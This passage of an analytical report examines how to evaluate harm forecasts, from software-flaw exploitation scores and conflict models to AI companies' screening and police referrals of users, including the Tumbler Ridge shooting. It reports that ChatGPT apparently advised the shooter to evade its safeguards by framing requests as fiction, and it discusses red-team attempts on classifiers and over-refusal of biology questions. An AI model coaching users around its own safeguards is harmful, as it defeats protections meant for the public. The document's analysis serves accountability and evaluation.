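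Every day the model estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. It bases the estimate on public information, such as the flaw's age, the product it affects and whether someone has posted code that exploits it. GitHub (2024), which displays the scores in its own database of flaws, gives the example of a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile. The model gives that flaw a 90.534% chance of being exploited within 30 days, which is higher than the chance it gives 95% of other flaws.

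Sensors on networks around the world then record which flaws attackers try to use. After the 30 days, anyone with that data can pick a threshold, such as 10%, and compare the flaws that scored above it with those that attackers exploited. EPSS users measure the result by *coverage* and *efficiency*, which Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* acknowledges are new names for sensitivity and precision.

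FIRST published a worked example for version 3 of the model, using 139,473 flaws as of October 1, 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of them over the next 30 days, a base rate of 2.8%. FIRST compared two rules for deciding what to fix. One was to fix every flaw rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity on the industry's standard scale, which measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Of these, exploited | Coverage | Efficiency |
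|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS score of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% | 65% |

The severity rule catches more of the exploited flaws, but it requires fixing more than half of all flaws, and the ones it selects are barely more likely to be exploited than flaws picked at random. The EPSS rule catches nearly two thirds of the exploited flaws with less than a twentieth of the work. An organisation that wants to catch more can lower the EPSS threshold and accept more work.

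Severity is a weak baseline, though, because it wasn't designed to forecast attacks. A better one, equivalent to last year's crime map, would be a list of the flaws attackers exploited last month, many of which will be exploited again. FIRST advises that evidence of current exploitation should override the score. The hardest and most valuable forecasts are therefore about flaws that attackers haven't used yet, and a single coverage figure for all flaws doesn't show how accurate those forecasts are.

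Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the current version, the fifth, for release on June 15, 2026. It covers all published flaws, of which there are more than 318,000. The company scored versions 4 and 5 on the same data from May 4, using a measure that is higher when a model ranks exploited flaws above the others. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, a 23% improvement. The announcement gives no coverage or efficiency figures, so it doesn't show how much work version 5 would save a security team.

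Part of the gain may come from fresher data. The company had released version 4 in March 2025, and models like this lose accuracy as their data ages. According to its makers, version 3 slowly lost a little accuracy over its two years in use. Outsiders don't have to rely on the developer's own test, because FIRST keeps the daily scores. Anyone with data on attacks since June can check version 5 on events that its developers could not have seen.

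The main blind spot is undetected exploitation. Most of the sensors recognise an attack by matching it to the known pattern of a particular flaw, so they are best at detecting widespread attacks over the internet. If a spy agency quietly uses a flaw against three embassies, the flaw is recorded as unexploited. The model then learns that such flaws are safe, and its developers see no error.

Undetected attacks distort the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose that in the FIRST example attackers had secretly exploited another 1,000 flaws, of which the EPSS rule had flagged 100. Efficiency would rise from 65% to 68%, because 100 apparent false alarms were correct. Coverage would fall from 63% to 52%, because the rule missed the other 900. A bank worried about mass criminal attacks could still rely on the published figures, but an embassy worried about covert attacks should not. EPSS also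 does not score flaws that have no CVE number, including those only the attacker knows about.

CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, evaluated version 2 in 2022 and advised organisations not to rely on it yet. It had developed a competing way of ranking flaws, so it was not neutral, and the model has since changed three times. CERT/CC's concern about the source of the exploitation data still applies.

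### Forecasting wars

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run VIEWS, a system that forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It makes monthly forecasts for countries and for map squares about 55 kilometres wide. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts the deaths, mostly from news reports, regardless of what VIEWS has forecast.

VIEWS also runs public competitions. In the first, teams had to forecast how state-based violence in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021, before those months had happened. The organisers asked for the change rather than the level because the level is too easy to predict, since a country at war one month is usually at war the next. They measured the change on a logarithmic scale, after adding one to each death count, which gives a new war much more weight than a similar rise in deaths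 in an existing one. A rise from no deaths to 100 counts as 4.6, and a rise from 100 to 200 counts as 0.7.

Scoring was the hard part. Besides the usual squared error, the organisers used a new measure that added a penalty for forecasting a change in the wrong direction. A baseline that always forecast no change beat every team on that measure. Johannes Bracher and colleagues later explained why. If a country has a 20% chance of escalating and will otherwise stay quiet, a forecast of no change is closest to the truth most of the time, and the penalty makes forecasting any change riskier. The measure therefore gave teams a reason to forecast less change than they expected.

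The average of the teams' forecasts did better than a typical team's, which suggests that the teams had found real signals and that escalation can be forecast to some extent. But an agency that had judged analysts by this measure would have rewarded those who never warned of anything.

The next competition, whose forecasts covered July 2024 to June 2025, asked teams to submit a range of possible death tolls for each place and month, with the probability of each. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares that forecast with the actual toll, and lower scores are better.

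Suppose a peaceful country has a 10% chance of a month with 100 deaths and will otherwise have none. A forecaster who is certain of peace scores 0 in nine months out of ten and 100 in the tenth, an average of 10. One who states the true chances scores 1 in the quiet months and 81 in the violent one, an average of 9. The second forecaster's lower score is better, but only slightly, so it takes many countries and months to tell a good forecaster of rare escalations from one who never expects any.

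The organisers compared entries with simple baselines, including one that draws its forecast at random from the country's past year. That baseline is like predicting crime from last year's crime map, and it is hard to beat because most places change little. It fails when a new war starts, so an evaluation should also score those months separately.

### What makes event forecasts easier to test

Empirical Security had evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws a month when it built version 4 of EPSS, so a month of data is enough to compare two models. VIEWS has fewer escalations to learn from but can pool many countries over many months. A forecaster of crises in one region has neither thousands of events nor many countries to pool. SCSP (2025), a paper on AI and strategic warning from an American think tank, lists scarce and inconsistent data as one of the two main obstacles, because geopolitical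 events are rare and their triggers can be random.

Forecasts are also easier to check when they state probabilities. If EPSS is well calibrated, attackers should exploit about 100 of every 1,000 flaws it scores at 10%, and anyone can check this by counting. An assessor's "high-risk" label for a prisoner can't be checked this way, because nobody knows whether it means 5% or 50%. The label becomes testable if the assessor adds a probability and a time period, though the test will be weak with only six reoffenders.

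Both systems publish their forecasts before the outcome, and someone with no stake in the forecast records what happens. A sensor registers an attack on a flaw whatever its score. But Border Patrol officers use tips to decide which cars to search, so the agency's data suffer from the feedback described earlier. EPSS forecasts can also affect outcomes, because organisations fix high-scoring flaws first and attackers may then give up on them. However, some systems always remain unfixed, and attackers usually keep trying.

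A false alarm about a software flaw wastes an engineer's afternoon. Users of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) can tolerate errors in a third of its flags, and its scores can be public, because a score doesn't lead to a police visit. An agency that scores people has to keep the scores secret, but it could still record its forecasts as probabilities, set the forecast period in advance and let an inspector from outside the programme count the outcomes.

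### Predictions about an attack that has not happened

Pooling does not help with an event that has never occurred. In October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* through the Belfer Center. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to work out how. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

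Readers can check the predictions in 2030 partly because the paper defined the event in advance. Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the event must be a terrorist incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. An AI agent that accidentally caused more than $1 billion in damage would not count, because no terrorist would be involved.

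Casper also expects the attacker to have used either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model, which people can reach only through the company's service. It is easy to check whether a model was open-weight, but harder to judge whether a closed model was poorly safeguarded. If terrorists use a closed model to kill 50 people, almost everyone will say afterwards that its safeguards were poor, so the prediction could hardly fail. The forecasters could make it testable by saying now what counts as poor, for example that outside testers could get past the safeguards within a day's work.

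The term "AI-enabled" needs similar care, because an attacker may have used a chatbot only to ask about bus times. Forecasters could appoint a panel in advance to decide whether the model gave help that the attacker would have struggled to find elsewhere.

Falsifiable predictions are still weaker than EPSS forecasts unless each has a probability, which is needed to score them properly. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a prediction that came true and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. If the forecasters had given all nine predictions an 80% chance and seven came true, their score would be (7 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 9, or 0.17. Someone who had said 50% to everything would score 0.25. That would be a modest success, and a smaller one than it appears, because all nine predictions concern a single attack. If the attacker used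 a different kind of model from the one expected, several predictions might fail together.

Predictions about how an attack will happen also can't be tested until it happens. Forecasters can avoid the wait by adding the chance of an attack by a given date, so that a year without one is evidence too. They could also apply the same nine predictions to smaller incidents, such as AI-assisted attacks that kill five people or cause $10 million of damage. There should be more of those, and a forecaster who is consistently wrong about them deserves less trust about the large one. This check could start now, though it is imperfect because smaller attackers may use different tools.

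## AI developers' forecasts of violence and misuse by their users

AI developers screen the conversations of hundreds of millions of users for signs of violence or misuse, and sometimes report a user to the police. A terrorist who used a commercial chatbot would be using a service that already looks for such people. Developers publish far less about how accurate their screening is than FIRST publishes about its forecasts for software flaws.

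### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI published the fullest account of such a process on April 28, 2026, eleven weeks after a ChatGPT user carried out a mass shooting. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) appeared the next day, so the company probably wrote its account with litigation in mind.

Software raises flags, trained staff review them in context, and investigators rate the few serious cases against structured criteria, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts on hard cases. The company then decides whether to tell the police. Blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, catch material that someone has already identified. Classifiers and reasoning models assess everything else.

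OpenAI has not said what the structured criteria are. The prison instruments in the previous section also rely on structured judgment, but researchers have at least tested whether two assessors using them reach the same answer. OpenAI could run the same test in a week by giving two investigators the same 100 cases.

Mistakes leave more evidence at some stages than at others. Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI says it reviews the appeals, so the share that succeed would roughly indicate how often bans are wrongful, though it would miss harmless users who don't appeal. A referred user may not know there is anything to appeal. A wrongly dismissed flag usually comes to light only if somebody gets hurt. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a possible example from a lawsuit. OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged a man's account over "mass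 casualty weapons", and the company suspended it, then restored it after a human review. By January 2026 police had arrested him, and he faced charges that included communicating bomb threats.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to one of the later lawsuits, the reason was "gun violence activity and planning". Staff debated whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they decided the conversations did not show credible and imminent planning, the threshold for a referral at the time. The user opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

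OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it did not find the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account until her name became public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that it would now refer such an account. In the letter, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that under the more flexible criteria OpenAI could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the loosening came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have caught its own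 miss by applying the new criteria to accounts it had banned for violence under the old ones. O'Leary does not mention any such review. Any organisation that lowers a threshold should rerun its old cases, both to find people it would now act on and to learn how many more cases meet the new threshold.

Seven families sued OpenAI in April. In September, thirty more people who were at the school sued, and the province of British Columbia filed its own suit, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The main factual dispute is over who decided not to tell the Canadian police. According to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team, which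 handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision, and denied that politics or public relations played any part.

The two accounts call for different remedies. If the plaintiffs are right, the forecast was good and somebody overrode it, so looser criteria would not have helped. If Kwon is right, staff applied a rule that was too strict for this case, or misjudged the case under it. A record of each reviewer's recommendation next to the final decision would show which account is right, and the lawsuits may force OpenAI to produce one if it exists. On December 3 a federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, except for narrow redactions and the passages about making weapons. The chat logs can show what information the reviewers had, but not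 what they recommended.

OpenAI has since asked the courts to dismiss the suits. It argues that it does not have the legal duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post that retells a TechCrunch report.

### What one missed attacker says about a threshold

OpenAI missed a murderer, but that alone doesn't show its threshold for reporting users was too high, because every threshold short of reporting everyone misses somebody. Suppose a company bans 10,000 users a year for violent conversations, and 100 of them would go on to attack someone. These numbers are invented, as are the three referral rules below.

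| Whom the company refers | Users referred | Of these, future attackers | Attackers missed | Share of the added referrals who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only users with an explicit, dated plan | 300 | 40 | 60 | 13% |
| Also users whose plans lack a date or target | 1,500 | 70 | 30 | 2.5% |
| Everyone it bans for violence | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0.4% |

Sixty tragedies like Tumbler Ridge would happen each year under the first rule, and 30 under the second. A reporter who uncovered one of them could not tell which rule the company was using. The choice between the rules depends on the last column, and on how the harm of a needless police visit compares with the good a justified one does. With the invented figures in the second section, a visit needed a 9% chance of a real case, so the first rule passes and the second fails. If a justified visit did 100 times as much good as a needless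 one does harm, the second would pass too.

One missed attacker is almost no evidence about the last column. The public knows about this user because she killed people. If 500 other users wrote similar things in 2025 and hurt nobody, newspapers would not have reported on them, and only OpenAI could count them. Investigators who reread her conversations now also know about the killings, which makes her messages look more like warnings. A fairer test would mix her June 2025 conversations with those of several hundred other banned users, remove the names, and ask threat assessors who had not followed the case to rank them. The release of the logs will make that harder, because assessors may recognise her conversations.

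Nobody knows whether a referral to the police in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later. That would have depended on what the police found and what they could lawfully do about a teenager who had not yet committed a violent crime.

The failure to detect the second account was not a failure of forecasting. Finding a banned user who has come back puts few harmless people at risk, so there is hardly any trade-off to weigh. The case also shows a weakness of bans, because after closing the first account, OpenAI could no longer see what its owner was planning unless it recognised her when she returned.

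### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI has published only one figure for violence referrals, "over 200" for July to September 2026. Without figures for earlier quarters, outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria raised the number. Rijo lists other omissions, including the countries and agencies involved, how many cases involved a threat to a specific person, and how many led to arrests or charges.

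OpenAI wrote that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One is about a farmer in Brazil who allegedly told ChatGPT over two months that he planned to kill his young son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and objects that OpenAI passed on only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The arrest was therefore on about June 20, so this referral cannot be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

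The other report is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, apparently the one that The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, covered by quoting the Palm Beach Post. A man had told ChatGPT about lying in wait, armed, at his former girlfriend's gym. A deputy who read two months of his messages saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning. The man was also harassing the woman in real life, and she had blocked him. This is much better evidence than the Brazilian case, because part of it comes from someone other than the suspect. But OpenAI picked both cases, just as Los Angeles could have picked two good ones for LASER, so they don't show how often such forecasts are right.

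OpenAI does publish exact numbers where outsiders set the rules. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data and 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material, which American law requires companies to report once they find it. At that rate, OpenAI sends about 300 child-safety reports for every violence referral. The gap is due more to the difference between the tasks than to how common the two problems are. An abuse image is already illegal when software finds it, and much of this material matches known files, whereas a violence referral is mostly a judgment about the future.

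The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first covering July to December 2026. It has not committed to publishing any particular statistics. Six statistics would be enough for a basic evaluation.

| Figure | What an evaluator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Accounts that software flagged | How selective the software is |
| Accounts that staff reviewed, and how many flags they dismissed | How often people and software disagree |
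| Referrals, by country and by version of the criteria | What a change of threshold did to the number |
| Threats that police confirmed with evidence from outside the chat | Precision |
| Users whom police investigated and cleared | How many harmless people the referrals reached |
| Attacks by users whom the company had not referred | The least it can have missed |

Of these measures, a company could estimate precision now. If police confirmed 14 of 200 referrals, the precision would be 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 11%. That is a usable estimate from one quarter's cases, and one employee could follow up all 200. The company needs police forces to report the outcomes. OpenAI promised Canada direct points of contact so that referrals would arrive quickly, and police could send the outcomes back through the same contacts.

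Misses are harder to count. OpenAI found the shooter's second account by searching for her name after the police released it, and it could run the same search after every serious attack. The search would overlook attackers who had used false names. It would also find attackers who had used ChatGPT only for unrelated things, such as recipes, so the company would have to decide in advance which conversations count as misses. Dividing the confirmed threats by the confirmed threats plus the known misses would then give an upper limit on sensitivity. Until OpenAI publishes such figures, outsiders can only enter prompts and observe the results, which is the lowest of the four levels of access described earlier.

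### Written threats to Claude

Anthropic has said even less about numbers. Two of its referrals became news in autumn 2026. In one, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote to Claude on September 26 that she would attack the county sheriff's office, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it and judged the threat credible, and the company told the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home. She is charged with making a written threat, a second-degree felony in Florida. According to Wilkins, the sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

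The other referral came from San Francisco, where a user allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, points out that the company made both referrals within six weeks and has published no threshold for either. Anthropic could hardly have ignored the threat, but when a company judges a threat against its own chief executive, someone outside the company should check the decision afterwards.

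The Florida arrest does not show that the forecast was correct. The charge is for writing the message, so the same text prompted the referral and proves the offence. If arrests for written threats counted as confirmation, a company that reported every user who typed an explicit threat could claim a precision near 100%, even if none of them would have carried it out. The arrest also makes this a suppressed outcome, since nobody will learn what she would have done without it.

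Evidence from outside the conversation would help show whether a threat was serious. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes Tom's Hardware as reporting that the woman later mentioned acquiring a new gun. If deputies found that she had bought one after the first threat, that would make an attack more likely, although many people in Florida buy guns for other reasons. A visit to the building, a written plan or a message to a friend would be stronger evidence. A company that wants to know whether its referrals are good should ask the police what they found and give the charge itself almost no weight.

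Even a conviction may be uncertain, because some laws on threats assume that the threat reached another person or that another person could have seen it. Whether text typed to a chatbot qualifies is an open question.

### What companies tell users in advance

That legal point comes from *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study so far of referral policies. It applies contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information remains subject to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. A doctor can pass a patient's words to a specialist without breaching privacy, but not to the patient's employer. Under this theory, secrecy matters less than whether a new flow of information fits the norms of the original setting.

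The researchers followed a chatbot conversation through detection, review, referral and later use in court, and asked at each stage what had changed. Because there are no settled norms for chatbots, the researchers chose their own starting point, which is that a conversation exists to produce an answer and a company must justify using it for anything else. They then derived eight criteria from American rules on when therapists, doctors and email providers may break confidentiality. Some criteria are required, some are recommended, and the rest are "presumptive", meaning that a company can depart from them only under narrow exceptions it has published beforehand.

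Three of the researchers independently read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, all collected in October 2026. Their final judgments were unanimous in 41 of 48 cases.

| Criterion | Strength | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious danger to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| The harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI |
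| An identifiable target | Presumptive | None |
| A person decides, from facts in the conversation, using factors published in advance | Required | Only OpenAI says that people decide, and none publishes the factors |
| A suitable recipient, so that self-harm cases do not go to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI |
| Only the necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft says it limits the amount |
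| Separate limits on use in prosecutions | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed, since companies cannot set them |
| Notice of criteria and procedure beforehand, and of the referral afterwards | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI gives both criteria and procedure, and none promises to tell users afterwards |

OpenAI's good marks depend on the researchers' decision to judge it by its safety notice, which limits referrals to imminent danger to others. Its later privacy policy still allows sharing information with governments to protect rights and property. If the researchers had used that policy instead, they would have found that no company has narrowed its referrals. OpenAI could remove the doubt with one sentence in the privacy policy. Anthropic's documents allow disclosure to prevent serious harm to a person or to property, at the company's "sole discretion",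 so the woman in Florida could not have learned from them what the company would disclose.

The study examines what companies promise in their documents, and Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. A company with excellent documents could still be wrong about most of the people it reports. Evaluators still need the documents, because without a published rule nobody can distinguish a bad rule from staff who ignore a good one. Inspectors had this difficulty with LASER's undefined "quality" contacts.

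The researchers are asking for the factors behind a decision, such as target, means, timing and preparation, not the detection algorithm. Publishing these factors would tell attackers little they could not guess. CP24 cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to get around its safeguards by describing her scenarios as fictional.

Their treatment of imminence is more debatable. They would normally reserve police referrals for imminent danger to an identifiable target. They would make an exception when a conversation reveals concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon or scouting a location, and a human reviewer has confirmed both the intent and a realistic chance of an attack. They worry that OpenAI's looser criteria drift towards reporting people for what they might do. That is fair, but a rule about imminence is also a forecast, though over a shorter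 period, so police can check it sooner.

### Should the law require referrals?

American law mostly leaves the decision to the company. The Stored Communications Act, which protects the contents of email, allows but does not require providers to hand over messages in an emergency involving death or serious injury. Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled, and the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had not shown that it does.

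Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs the nonprofit Maiden Labs, told Bond that such incidents show the danger of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He said the people who check the safety systems are the ones who make money from them. A legal duty to report would take the decision away from anyone concerned about a company's reputation, which is especially important if the plaintiffs are right about June 2025. It would also help evaluators, because every company's reports would go to one place, where someone could follow up on what happened.

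One precedent is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Cheon and colleagues cite Lior's proposal that courts apply a narrow version of this duty to AI companies, case by case. The comparison with therapists is limited because a reviewer at an AI company has a transcript from a stranger, who may be writing a novel, whereas a therapist has met the patient, may have known them for years, and can ask more questions later.

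The first civil-liberties objection is that some users, including people a chatbot might have steered to a crisis line, will keep dark thoughts to themselves if they fear that sharing them will bring the police. The evidence for this comes from government surveillance. After Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, as did searches for terms that people thought might interest the authorities. Nobody has measured whether referring chatbot users to the police has the same effect, and a study could start with the Florida arrest. A chilling effect would also make the forecasts worse, because the software can detect only what people type.

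Police responses can do harm as well. The legal scholar Mason Marks has warned that software that scans social media for suicide risk can lead to confrontations with officers and needless hospitalisation.

The economic objection seems to me the strongest one, and it is about incentives.

Suppose a law fines a company $10 million whenever a user it failed to report carries out an attack, and a needless report costs the company $100 in staff time. The harm to the people reported costs the company nothing, so it saves money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, everyone the classifier flagged was above that threshold, so the company would skip the human review and send the police all 1.2 million names.

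The child-safety reporting system may show what would happen if AI developers reported predicted violence to the police. Cheon and colleagues cite a Stanford study that found problems with the quality of the system's reports and more reports than the police could handle, even though those reports concern material that is already illegal.

A duty to publish outcomes is easier to defend than a duty to report people. It would expose companies that suppressed their investigators' warnings and companies that sent the police too many reports, and it would not reduce users' privacy if the figures were totals. It would not have forced a referral in June 2025, but lawmakers who want to require referrals would first need to know what share of them are right, which they can currently only guess.

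### Blocking a request and judging a person

Companies can also prevent harm without forecasting anything about the user. For example, ChatGPT refuses to explain how to build a bomb, whoever asks. OpenAI extended this approach in October 2026. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and will give teenagers no practical information about weapons even if nothing suggests violent intent.

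Refusals are much easier to evaluate than referrals. An expert can read a request and its answer and judge whether the answer would have helped someone make a weapon, without waiting years to see what the user does. Mistaken refusals also do less harm, since the user can reword the question.

Anthropic screens conversations with "constitutional classifiers", which look mainly for help with chemical and biological weapons. In January 2025 its researchers reported that an early version raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. A version they described a year later refused 0.05% of real requests. Real weapon-makers are so rare that nearly all those refusals must be mistakes, which makes 0.05% a good estimate of the false positive rate.

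At ten million requests a day, the company would refuse 5,000, which would be a tolerable nuisance. If it treated each refusal as a forecast that the user would build a weapon, it would have 5,000 new suspects a day.

An average refusal rate also hides which users are refused. If one request in 1,000 is about laboratory biology and all the refusals fall on those requests, an average of 0.05% means that half of the biologists' questions go unanswered. WDBO reports that Anthropic's recent models, such as Claude Fable 5, restrict a wide range of biology questions that have both peaceful and dangerous uses, because the company can no longer rule out that its models would help dangerous researchers. That may be the right decision, but Anthropic should publish the error rate for working biologists alongside it.

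Real traffic contains too few genuine attempts to measure sensitivity, so Anthropic relied on testers, who spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the later version. Their success rate shows how well the classifier stops people paid to beat it. This is a better test than old cases would be, though real attackers may have more time and different ideas.

Blocking dangerous requests does not always prevent violence. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If these figures are accurate, the software repeatedly detected dangerous requests, but its responses did not stop her. A long run of refusals on one account is a warning sign, and OpenAI's new safeguards will make some use of it. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence, and the company may pause the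 account if this happens several times. A pause is a mild response, which is appropriate because most of the people flagged this way will be harmless.

Cyber misuse lies between the two. Someone who uses a model to break into a company's network is already committing a crime, so finding them is detection, and the victim often notices too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Case studies like these include only misuse the company found, so they cannot show what it missed.

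Outside investigators could help estimate how many cyberattacks an AI developer misses. Suppose Anthropic finds 50 operations that used its model, security firms working from victims' networks find 40, and 20 are on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the firms' list is a fair sample of all operations, and Anthropic found half of that sample. The likely total is therefore about 100, of which 30 are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. Because Anthropic shares intelligence with other companies, the lists overlap more than independent ones would, and the true number of misses would be higher than this estimate.

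Developers have no such second list for biological weapons, because nobody has victims to work from. They can measure how well they block requests about these weapons, but any claim to know which users are dangerous will remain untested.

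## A validation plan for a threat-forecasting tool

Police forces mostly tested their forecasting tools after buying them, if they tested them at all. An agency or AI developer can test a threat-forecasting tool before anyone acts on its forecasts, starting with the checks that take the least effort and dropping the tool if it fails one. Each step of such a plan addresses a mistake made in predictive policing.

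### Putting the test in writing

Suppose an AI developer wants a tool that identifies users who are preparing an attack. The example and its numbers are invented. Before anyone sees a result, the team should settle six points in a dated document and give a copy to someone outside the project.

| | Entry in the example | Police failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Preparation for an attack, meaning an identifiable target and a concrete step such as trying to buy a gun, with some evidence from outside the flagged conversation | The developers of Most Serious Violence settled on a definition after seeing which gave the best precision |
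| Time horizon | 30 days after the score | Chicago's officers could see scores for 11 months after they expired |
| Population | Accounts that the company's existing software already flags for violence | Chicago scored people arrested for speeding but not shooting victims who had never been arrested |
| Response | An investigator reads the account and may suspend it temporarily | Chicago's commanders received a list of names and no instructions |
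| Baseline | The 1,000 accounts a quarter that staff now choose for a full reading | PredPol's best-known result compares patrols with no patrols |
| Pass mark | Precision clearly above what the response requires, and clearly at least ten more threats than staff find | Chicago was using the fifth version of its list when RAND reported no benefit from the first |

"Clearly" means that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval passes the mark. With the costs invented earlier for the chatbot, a suspension requires at least a 1% chance that the user is a real case, and a police visit requires at least 9%.

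The outcome is the easiest entry to get wrong. The developers of Most Serious Violence picked whichever of five definitions gave the best precision, which is a reasonable way to find something a model can forecast. But the best of five noisy results is partly luck, so the chosen definition needs to be tested on data not used to choose it.

The change also altered the tool's purpose, since it no longer looked for first-time offenders. According to the National Data Analytics Solution's *Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020), many of the highest scorers were now people the police already knew well and had tried to steer away from violence. The developers doubted that focusing on them was the best use of officers' time.

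### Later data, then live data

The first test uses old cases. If the developer trained the tool on data up to the end of June, the evaluator tests it on cases from July to September without disclosing the outcomes. Each case must contain only what an analyst could have seen on the day of the forecast. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025), guidance from the body that sets standards for police in England and Wales, tells forces to test every tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had.

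Some vendors will not hand over the model. In its 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office, OMB, tells federal agencies in that position to query the service and observe its outputs, or to send the vendor test data and get results back. An evaluator who sends data should leave out the outcomes, and should never reuse those cases because the vendor has seen them.

A tool that passes then goes through a silent run, which Geolitica's software got in Plainfield only by accident.

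Medicine has better examples. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On images held back from the original collection, its area under the curve was 0.90. The researchers then ran it on new patients from August to December 2020 without showing doctors the results. The area under the curve fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model marked every kidney as obstructed.

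The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and more often had the obstruction on one side. Correcting for both barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the figure to 0.85. A retrained version scored 0.91 on a further group of patients. Testing on old images could not have exposed the fault, because all of them had gone through the same processing. A chatbot company that changes how it stores conversations could break a threat classifier in the same way, and nobody would notice without a live test.

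### Testing the reviewers

Any measure of the tool depends on the people who decide which flags were right. Los Angeles relied heavily on officers' recommendations for LASER without testing their judgment.

Evaluators can test reviewers with planted cases, which are invented or disguised accounts for which they already know the correct answer. Airports test X-ray operators this way by sometimes showing them a fictional weapon inside a real bag. For the chatbot, evaluators might plant 40 dangerous accounts adapted from court records and 60 harmless ones that look dangerous, such as a crime novelist's or a furious employee's.

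Suppose reviewers catch 34 of the 40 dangerous accounts and wrongly escalate three of the 60 harmless ones. Their sensitivity is 85% (interval 71% to 93%) and their false positive rate is 5% (2% to 14%). Even at that 5% rate, if the tool flags 1,000 accounts and 940 are harmless, reviewers would escalate 47 innocent people. This is why the written outcome requires evidence from outside the flagged conversation.

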